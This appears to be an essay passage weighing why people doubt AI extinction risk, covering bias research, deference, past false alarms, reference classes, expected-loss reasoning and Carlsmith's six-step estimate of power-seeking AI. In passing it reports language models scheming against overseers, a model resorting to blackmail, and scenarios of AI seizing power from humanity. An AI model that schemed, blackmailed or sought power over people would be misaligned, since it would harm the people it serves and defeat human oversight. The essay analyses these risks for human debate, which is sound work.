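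People's feelings also respond weakly to the size of a disaster. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay to reduce it. Writers on extinction often cite such results, but the results explain indifference to extinction better than disbelief in it. Feeling no worse about a billion deaths than about a million gives a person no reason to think a billion deaths less likely.

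Other people's calm probably contributes too. In a well-known experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three unsuspecting participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke only 38% of the time, and when a participant sat with two actors who ignored it, the figure fell to 10%. Each person looks at the others, sees no alarm and concludes that nothing is wrong. Anyone who reasons that a real threat would have caused a bigger reaction by now may be making the same mistake. (Since the public warnings of September 2026, there has also been rather less calm to observe.)

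Yudkowsky himself warned against relying on explanations like these. He wrote that every true idea that makes someone uncomfortable "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error", and that critics should find the factual mistakes in a view before diagnosing the people who hold it.

### Declining to be argued into things

The best defence of the first reaction is Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), which doesn't mention AI. It starts from a friend's complaint that people don't accept the conclusions of arguments they cannot fault. Alexander at first agreed, then decided that a world where people accepted such conclusions would be terrible. As a young man he had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then felt the same about the rebuttals, and about the rebuttals to the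 rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he should ignore the arguments and believe the professors.

The reasoning agrees with probability theory. If false claims come with arguments just as convincing as those for true claims, a convincing argument is no evidence that a claim is true. In practice, true claims are probably somewhat easier to argue for. Suppose a skilled advocate can make a persuasive case for 90% of true but strange claims and for 30% of false ones. Hearing a persuasive case should then raise a 1% probability to about 3%. Alexander thinks most people are right to refuse weird beliefs, because otherwise any swindler or politician could talk them into anything. He adds that the few who take strange arguments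 seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are the only people who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

This policy supports less scepticism about AI than it first seems to. Alexander could defer to archaeologists because they agree that Velikovsky was wrong. AI researchers don't agree that the danger is imaginary, so someone who can't judge the arguments and defers to them will end up uncertain. The policy also applies to clever arguments that everything will be fine, which are no easier for an outsider to check.

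The forecaster Nuño Sempere knows the arguments well and still distrusts them. He felt uneasy about estimates as high as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because of the concepts the arguments rely on. Many early arguments imagined idealised reasoning machines that do not much resemble the neural networks companies later built, and he could not tell which worries still applied. Other arguments show that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be dangerous, which implies that systems become dangerous at some level of intelligence, but not that they will reach that level soon.

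Sempere uses an example from economics to show how such reasoning can fail. A tax on the value of land seems unable to distort anyone's decisions, because nobody can respond by making less land. But somebody has to measure the land's value, and measuring it may reintroduce the inefficiency. He thinks problems like this get worse in predictions about events ten or thirty years away. His worry about outdated concepts is somewhat weaker now that experimenters have caught language models scheming against their overseers, because competent scheming was one of the behaviours he thought might not carry over from the older theories. But behaviour in a test is still far from a takeover, and his doubts about the longer inference remain.

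Sempere also worries that a small, clever community has spent years building the case for danger, while no community has put the same effort into the case against. People who find the idea silly go and work on something else. His colleagues in a forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time opponents and so have an answer to every common objection, whether or not Christianity is true. Each newcomer to AI risk arrives with a different objection and loses to people who have heard it before. This is a good reason not to treat winning such debates as proof. But the imbalance doesn't show how large the distortion is, and Sempere's own estimate, after allowing for this, was still around 10%.

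### Who is raising the alarm

A simpler reason for suspicion is that people who talk about extinction may gain from doing so. Swoboda and colleagues discuss several versions of this charge. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and she questions the credibility of people who first praise the technology and then warn about it. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday stories encourage an AI race between nations, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation.

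The charge returned in September 2026, when Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that the new round of warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Benthall supports AI regulation and admits that he may benefit from the fear himself. He also questions whether the people giving the warnings are competent to judge the risk. Most of the warnings come from people who work on AI, but whether anybody could engineer a virus that kills everyone is a question for biologists, and whether machines could dominate humanity is partly a question for social scientists.

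Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reply that many of those who signed the best-known public statement on extinction were academics, politicians and members of civil society with no such stake. They also find no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and think the success of ChatGPT explains both the warnings and the investment. Nielsen thinks it "too glib" to explain either side's views by self-interest. The co-founder of an AI company told him, more or less, that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, warns of doom to get rich from speaking fees. Nielsen asks why Hinton would give up the chance of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in shares to earn hundreds of thousands from talks. He adds that although sceptics may profit from AI, they have a much greater interest in staying alive.

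A speaker's motives matter most to listeners who cannot check the argument, because they have to rely on the speaker's word. They have reason to give more weight to testimony that goes against the speaker's interests than to testimony that serves those interests. This favours Hinton and the Anthropic researcher who resigned shortly before his shares vested. It counts against executives who warn of extinction while raising money, and equally against executives who say there is nothing to worry about. Considering motives does not answer Benthall's point about competence.

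### Belief has psychological causes too

Most explanations of disbelief can also explain belief. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which a wheel of fortune stopped at either 15 or 65 before participants estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one, even though participants had watched the wheel spin. He argued that if a random number can shift a judgement that far, a whole film should shift it further, and he complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical cases. Science fiction may therefore make the danger feel silly to some people and familiar to others. Nielsen, who is worried himself, criticises much of the writing on his own side for being bombastic and overconfident, and for confusing plausible fiction with fact.

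General feelings of liking or disliking also affect how risky people think a technology is. Finucane and colleagues gave people information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and found that those who came to see greater benefits also saw smaller risks, though the information didn't mention risk. Information about risks likewise changed how people judged the benefits. Yudkowsky recalls that when he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. By the same mechanism, someone who detests technology companies may find it easy to believe that their products will kill everyone.

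Group loyalty also influences both sides. Nielsen says people align themselves with the optimistic, well-funded tribe, which will keep looking right for years because AI will at first bring large benefits. Sempere observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the worried live, tend to become more worried, and he suspects social pressure. He had helped at a rationality camp for teenagers and was disturbed by how receptive people become to strange ideas, true or false, when organisers separate them from their ordinary lives. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that social pressure could also explain some survey results. Field found that 29% of the experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence thought future AI would be a mere tool, compared with 41% of the others. The more familiar group may differ because they learned something true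 or because they spent time among people who already saw AI as more than a tool.

Guests on the podcast that Koçak and colleagues analysed used psychology against each other in this way. Six speakers blamed complacency and denial for the slow response to AI's dangers. Two said that a century of robot stories had conditioned people to expect a robot takeover, and one attributed the fear to status anxiety among prominent men who are used to being the cleverest person in the room. All of these explanations could be partly true without settling whether AI is dangerous.

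### When a gut feeling is worth trusting

Psychologists have a better test of an intuition than asking what caused it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Intuition is a form of recognition, and it becomes reliable only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

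Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, using cues they could not at first put into words. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the price of a share already reflects any useful public information. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. The experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for years were no better at long-term prediction than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century doctor was proud of sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands to confirm his hunches.

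A feeling about whether superintelligence would destroy humanity meets neither condition. Nobody has seen even one civilisation build superintelligence, let alone enough of them to learn the signs, and the feedback would come too late to use. Humanity's survival of every earlier technology is feedback of a sort, but it may be no more reassuring than the years without a flood before a dam fails. The dread that some people feel doesn't meet the conditions either. The strength of either feeling doesn't show whether it is right, because Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and that correct intuitions feel no different from mistaken ones.

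Parts of the reaction may be better founded. Kahneman and Klein stress that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. An engineer who trains AI models gets quick, frequent feedback on how the models fail, and a biologist knows how often laboratory procedures go wrong. Their hunches on those points deserve weight. Ordinary people have experience with salesmen, so they may be better at sensing that someone is overselling a story than at judging how the story would end.

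Experts' trained intuition can mislead them in a new domain. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives," that the atomic bomb would never go off, but his real expertise was in explosives that worked differently. Enrico Fermi, who would later build the first nuclear reactor, answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction could make a weapon. Nielsen describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, which revealed that they had opposite instincts about whether some cheap technology could end humanity. Their instincts came from different professional backgrounds, and neither man could prove that his was right.

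### What people conclude and what they feel

Some people find the arguments for AI risk convincing but don't feel that the danger is real. When Joe Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He went on to study the subject professionally, and the arguments persuaded him, but the danger still didn't feel real. He could picture a nuclear war or a plague, but when he asked a colleague how to imagine an AI killing everyone, the colleague answered "whirling knives". For a time he took his calm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

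In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) he explains why he came to trust that calm less. People who know that they will die can still be shocked when a doctor shows them the scans. Similarly, new language models impressed him at a gut level even though he had expected, in the abstract, that they would be about that good. If people have a gut reaction to something they had already predicted, their earlier gut feeling did not take into account information they had.

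Carlsmith tests this by checking whether a person's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is, as consistency requires. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They would put the probability of doom at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% if the model turned out less capable. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But if they rely on intuition before seeing the model, they may guess that a frighteningly capable one would raise their probability only to 20%, and so report 18% today.

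The same rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. If a probability *p* has a chance *q* of rising to *x* times its present value, then *p* must be at least *q* × *x* × *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Carlsmith found that he had broken this rule. He had published a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then, which implied about an 8% chance of doom if that AI did exist. He expected to be much more worried than an 8% chance would warrant once he faced such machines, so he decided that 5% was too low.

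A person can expect to become somewhat more worried without being inconsistent. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will indicate this. The passengers should therefore expect, with 80% probability, to pass that point without seeing a sign and to raise their estimate to 10%, but they should not expect to raise it to 50%. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. A reader who had thought this unlikely had good reason to become more worried, while one who had long expected it had much less reason to.

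The test is awkward for the sceptical forecasters of 2023, whose median estimates for 2100 were 90% for very powerful AI and 0.12% for catastrophe. Anyone who shares these estimates would have to put the risk at no more than about 0.13% even after learning that such AI was certain to arrive. If they suspect that this news would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate today should be at least 0.9%.

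A sceptic can reply that people do not always judge a danger better when they are close to it and afraid. Carlsmith accepts that a person with a phobia of flying should ignore the terror they will feel on the plane. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen much more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Anyone who puts the probability of doom at 99.99% has to believe there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

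## Past predictions of doom and the burden of proof

Some people dismiss AI catastrophe because they remember warnings that overpopulation would starve hundreds of millions of people and that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Neither disaster happened, so they expect this one not to happen either.

Ben Landau-Taylor gives the fullest recent version of this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). After the First World War, politicians and writers across the West feared that the next war would end civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out civilisation in Europe. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution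 and global warming. Each time, Landau-Taylor argues, intellectuals showed that a catastrophe was possible in principle and then leapt to claiming it was near. Activists and journalists dropped the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years most people lost interest. He concludes that people should insist on an argument with no missing steps, because such stories always find a large audience, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe.

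Yann LeCun uses the record of past predictions more bluntly, comparing fears about AI to old fears about coffee, according to algon33's *The doomers were right*. Coffee is an awkward example, because rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them. Scott Alexander replied to the comparison in Astral Codex Ten that one false alarm proves almost nothing, because everybody already knew that people sometimes worry needlessly. People have also worried too little, for example about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who cites past false alarms as evidence has to show that they are more common than ignored warnings, and Alexander doubts that anybody has. Covid is a recent case of an ignored warning. According to *On AI Doom*, a Substack essay, disease experts had predicted a pandemic for decades, but in 2019 the United States had 12 million usable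 N95 masks in stock against an estimated need of 3.5 billion.

### What the earlier warnings were about

The record is also less relevant to extinction than it first appears.

| Warning | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air war, 1930s | The end of European civilisation | The war came, and civilisation survived it |
| Nuclear war | The collapse of civilisation, or extinction | No large nuclear war has taken place |
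| Population growth, 1968 | Hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s | Death rates from famine fell by about 99% between the 1960s and the 2010s |
| Ozone loss, 1980s | Dangerous ultraviolet radiation | Governments restricted the chemicals responsible, and the ozone layer is recovering |
| Year 2000 computer bug (Y2K) | Widespread failure of essential systems | Organisations repaired their computers, and only minor faults followed |
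| Large Hadron Collider, 2000s | A black hole that would swallow the Earth | Nothing, as physicists had expected |

*On AI Doom* looks for past fears of human extinction that lasted for years and had serious support from experts. It finds only one close match, nuclear weapons. The warning that a large nuclear war could cause extinction hasn't failed, because nobody has fought one. There may be other reasons to doubt it. Landau-Taylor notes that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere faster than the models behind nuclear winter predicted. But that evidence comes from studying smoke, not from counting failed predictions. The warning about superintelligence also depends on a condition that hasn't been met yet.

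Some warnings fail because people act on them. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes this as a paradox, in which the more convincing an argument that something threatens humanity, the more likely people are to prevent the threat. The ozone layer is one example. In the computer model described in NASA's *The World We Avoided by Protecting the Ozone Layer*, nearly two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 without international controls on ozone-destroying chemicals, and five minutes of sun in Washington would have caused sunburn. Instead, levels of these chemicals over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since around 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The hole's size still varies from year to year, but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest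 in a decade* (2026) reported that the long-term recovery remained on track.

Y2K is harder to judge. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, and *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defended the expense as necessary. But the committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", since many countries had started their repairs late. It suggested that these countries had done more work in the last two months than anybody realised, and that their contingency plans had worked well. Experts had also overestimated the danger from chips built into other equipment. In early 1999 they expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but by the end of the year testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. One research firm, quoted in Computerworld, thought the world had overspent by about $70 billion. Estimates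 of total spending ran from $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate, so even this firm accepted most of the spending as justified.

The population bomb is the sceptics' best example. Defenders of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, such as the campaign group Population Connection, say that he meant his 1968 warnings to prevent famine, and that nobody could have foreseen how much crop yields would rise. However, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes his prologue, where he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Someone who says that no action can prevent a disaster cannot later credit the warning with preventing it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, when the population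 was more than twice as large. Nielsen, who grew up with such fears, concludes that it is easy to confuse "my friends and I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution", a lesson that also applies to AI.

### A record that cannot contain extinction

Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people looking back would see a past without human extinction whether humanity had been safe all along or merely lucky.

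Humanity's survival so far may still be evidence that extinction is unlikely, even though no one would be left to observe the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how well this reasoning applies to the survival of a species. The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors, because if new technologies often killed a tenth of humanity, people would be around to record it. The rarity of such disasters is therefore better evidence for sceptics than the absence of extinction, but it is weak evidence about a danger that would give no smaller warnings first.

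### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which someone takes a starting probability for a new case. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock shows why choosing one is difficult with the example of whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class might give a different starting probability.

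The obvious reference class for AI is new technologies, none of which has ended humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* cases without the event. After a thousand technologies, that is about 0.1%. The other common reference class is arrivals of a more capable species or society, which have often ended badly for those already there. Suppose someone who uses this class starts with a probability of 20%.

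Comparing AI with past technologies and comparing it with species that displaced others both leave out important differences. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies. They treat superintelligence as an exception because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build still more powerful technologies. The comparison with humans hunting mammoths leaves out that people choose how to train AI systems and can discard the ones they dislike. Mammoths had no such control over humans, nor did any other earlier species over its successor.

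Someone who cannot decide between the classes should take an average, weighted by how well each seems to fit. Equal weights give a starting probability of about 10%. Even a 5% weight on the more capable species gives about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for new technologies alone. A sceptic who wants to stay near 0.1% has to be almost certain that the comparison with other species is wrong.

The probability people start with affects what they conclude from new evidence. Suppose researchers catch an AI system deceiving its overseers, and everyone agrees this is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each person should multiply their odds by ten. Someone who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%. Someone who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71%. The table shows the effect of further independent discoveries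 of the same strength.

| Discoveries | Starting from new technologies | Starting from more capable species |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 20% |
| One | 1% | 71% |
| Two | 9% | 96% |
| Three | 50% | 99.6% |

After one discovery, one person thinks catastrophe very unlikely and the other expects it, though neither has mishandled the evidence. With enough evidence their views would eventually converge, but only because they agree on how strong each discovery is as evidence, and in practice people dispute that too.

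### Extraordinary claims

Critics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The blogger daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, imagines the public answering AI warnings with an awkward chuckle and the question "thought experiments? That's the best you've got?" The principle is sound as probability theory. Someone who initially gives the danger a 0.1% chance of being real needs evidence 999 times as likely if it is real as if it isn't to reach even odds. But the principle doesn't settle which claim is extraordinary. The claim that a computer program will kill everyone sounds extraordinary, but so does the claim that people will build something far more capable than themselves and remain in charge of it permanently.

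Yudkowsky and Soares try to move the burden of proof to the optimists. They imagine somebody predicting that in two hundred years exactly eight whales will exist, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless something powerful is aiming for it. They think a future in which superintelligence treats people well is equally specific. Their argument is a good reason not to settle the question by counting happy and gloomy stories. But it does not show that survival is unlikely, because counting possible outcomes gives their probabilities only if they are about equally likely. AI companies are trying to bring about the friendly outcomes, so the dispute is over how well they can do that.

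In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object instead that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of how training shapes AI systems only explains results afterwards. They think such a theory should make predictions about existing systems, though they don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a murderous superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and resembles human misbehaviour. When chatbots are friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence, because companies train them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office.

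They are right that good behaviour is some evidence against catastrophe. If catching an AI system in a deception would raise someone's probability of catastrophe, then failing to catch one must lower it, by the consistency rule that Carlsmith applied to his own estimates. The drop may be small, since a dangerous system might also behave well while it was weak.

The charge that nothing could falsify the theory is overstated. An observation can test a theory only against a rival that predicts something else. People who thought AI would remain a passive tool made a different prediction from Yudkowsky and Soares, and the spread of AI agents is evidence against their view. People who expect a friendly superintelligence predict much the same events as Yudkowsky and Soares until it arrives, so the optimistic theory is also hard to test before then. Both sides could help by saying in advance what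 would change their minds, as the two groups of forecasters did in 2023.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they compare AI with asteroids, whose risk can be properly estimated. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no suitable record or reliable theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and even well-informed ones disagree by a factor of a hundred or more.

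Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy doesn't help much in judging how well they estimate very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the two answered different sets of questions, about events ranging from very unlikely to very likely, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to guess high.

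The figure of a hundred million is somewhat misleading, because only about one question in a hundred would concern an event rare enough for the flaw to matter. A test that asked only about rare events could be far shorter. After a thousand questions about one-in-a-million events, the second forecaster would have expected about ten to happen, and almost certainly none would have. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger point when they argue that forecasting rare floods or elections well does not show any skill at forecasting the behaviour of superintelligence.

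Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle for a democracy. But a company that builds a dangerous machine also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. And a government that allows development without naming a probability is still relying on the risk being low enough to justify that choice.

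Another reason Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" is that the outcome depends on what people do. He has heard employees of AI companies quote their probability as though their own choices could not change it. The useful figure for a decision is how much a particular action would change the risk.

### How small a risk is worth acting on

A simple expected-loss calculation uses that figure. An action is worth its cost if

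(reduction in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss if it happens) > (cost of the action).

If each life is valued at $1 million, far less than US agencies use when they assess safety rules, a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people now alive would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A $10 billion research programme would then be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 800,000. A long halt to AI development that cost the world $10 trillion would have to lower the probability by at least one in 800, or 0.125%.

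Even very sceptical people should therefore support some precautions. At the median sceptic's 2023 estimate of 0.12%, the research programme has to remove only about a thousandth of the risk to justify its cost. The halt would cost slightly more than it was worth even if it removed all of the risk. It looks worse still if it delays medicines that would have saved lives, or if only the careful companies stop. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a fifty-fifty chance of death would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response, and almost any version of the calculation supports that conclusion.

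The conclusion changes if the loss includes everybody who might ever live. There could be so many future people that even a minute reduction in risk would outweigh every other cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. Yudkowsky devised a related thought experiment, Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom developed. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay you with an enormous reward. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but however low you set its probability, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Since nobody should hand over the wallet, something must be wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.

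Philosophers have not agreed on what is wrong. One proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in 10,000. But then a danger with a one in 20,000 chance of happening each year would never deserve attention, even though its chance over a thousand years is about 5%. Another proposal is to treat a promise as less believable the larger the reward. This works against the stranger, who can always name a larger number. It has less effect on arguments about AI, because the number of people now at risk is limited.

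Alexander says that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning begins to go wrong. A probability of 1% is surely high enough to avoid the problem, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The case for modest precautions also holds without counting future generations, as the calculation above shows. Pascal's mugging is a better objection to someone who accepts that the probability is one in a trillion and still demands that AI come before everything else. The objection may also apply more to individual donors than to governments, because a single donation can change the probability of extinction by only a tiny amount, however large the total risk.

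## Why detailed scenarios look improbable and vague ones look empty

Someone who agrees that a 1% risk of catastrophe would justify precautions still has to decide whether the risk is anywhere near 1%. The obvious first question is how the catastrophe would happen. A detailed answer, like the story about Sable, seems too specific to come true, but if the answer is only that a superintelligence would find some way, critics reply that nobody has described a mechanism.

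### What detail does to a story

The complaint about detailed stories has a basis in probability theory. For any two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every future in which both happen is also a future in which the first one happens. A new detail can therefore lower a story's probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If a story has ten details, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story is right is only about 35%.

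Yet detail often makes a story feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy and described their experiments on it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 of them whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, but 85% chose it.

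Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That doesn't explain another of the experiments, in which no participant saw both options. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, and the more specific event seemed more than three times as likely.

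People make this error less often when they count cases. In a question about a health survey, 65% of respondents made the error when they estimated percentages, but 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. A reader of the Sable story could imagine 100 possible futures and ask how many contain an AI takeover that uses a disease designed by AI, and then how many contain an AI takeover of any kind. The second number must be at least as large as the first.

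So vivid stories about AI probably persuade some people more than they should, and readers who find such a story too specific to be likely are right. But that doesn't make its ending unlikely. Ruling out the Sable story lowers the probability of catastrophe only by the very small amount that story contributed. The same caution applies to detailed optimistic stories, in which AI cures diseases, companies correct each mistake in time and governments share out the gains.

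### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Other critics want more detail. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad." He understands the frustration, but he thinks three "persuasion paradoxes" make the request hard to meet.

First, a full description would itself be dangerous. The most direct way to show that somebody could destroy humanity would be to publish a recipe for doing it. Nielsen imagines clear, verifiable instructions for building a cheap antimatter bomb, which would prove the point but also create the danger. Even filling in one missing step could help someone build the bomb, so Nielsen thinks people should be glad that the arguments stay vague.

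The danger of publishing a recipe for catastrophe is a good reason to leave it out, but it doesn't explain many of the gaps that bother sceptics. A writer can safely explain why an AI system would seek power, or who would keep its power stations running after it had won. Scenarios where people gradually hand over control have no recipe to hide. And someone with a dangerous recipe could show it to a few trusted specialists, who could then tell everyone else whether it would work.

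In the second paradox, a convincing warning leads people to prevent the disaster it predicts, as happened with the ozone layer. This can excuse a failed prediction but not a weak argument, because an argument has to convince people before it can change what they do.

Nielsen's third paradox is that no pathway humans can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence. Novelists have a similar difficulty with characters much cleverer than themselves, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen's wording is slightly too strong, because people can describe things they can't do, such as holding a million conversations at once and remembering all of them. But the paradox applies to inventions, because a writer who could specify Sable's disease would not need Sable to design it.

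A scenario can therefore reasonably leave a superhuman invention unspecified. But people can use "a superintelligence would think of something" to fill any gap in a scenario, including gaps that no invention could fill. Nielsen accepts that even a superintelligence could not, for example, break the laws of physics or prove that two and two make five. He suggests asking separately whether a cheap and simple way to destroy the world exists and whether an AI system could discover it. People can discuss the first question without assuming that AI would have godlike powers.

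Nielsen points out that all three paradoxes hold whether the danger is real or "total baloney". Nobody would have published a complete pathway in either case, so its absence is only weak evidence against the danger. With asteroids, by contrast, he thinks the lack of any concrete scenario would be a reasonable ground for doubt. The paradoxes are not evidence for the danger either, and Nielsen thinks the current arguments on both sides are not very good. He compares the debate to one in physics, where the idea that moving clocks run slow once seemed absurd to him. Physicists had to accept that idea because of the evidence, but AI experts have no comparable evidence that would compel them to agree.

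### Carlsmith's six steps

A writer can avoid both extremes by dividing the argument into a few broad steps and estimating the probability of each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. It covers only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power over people would let them do.

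Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
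| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for doubt at each step. At the third, he thought developers might train away most of the tendency to seek power, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. At the fourth, he expected warning shots and thought people might respond to them well. The fifth step requires the harm to grow from $1 trillion of damage, which he equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas, to the defeat of humanity, which is a very large increase.

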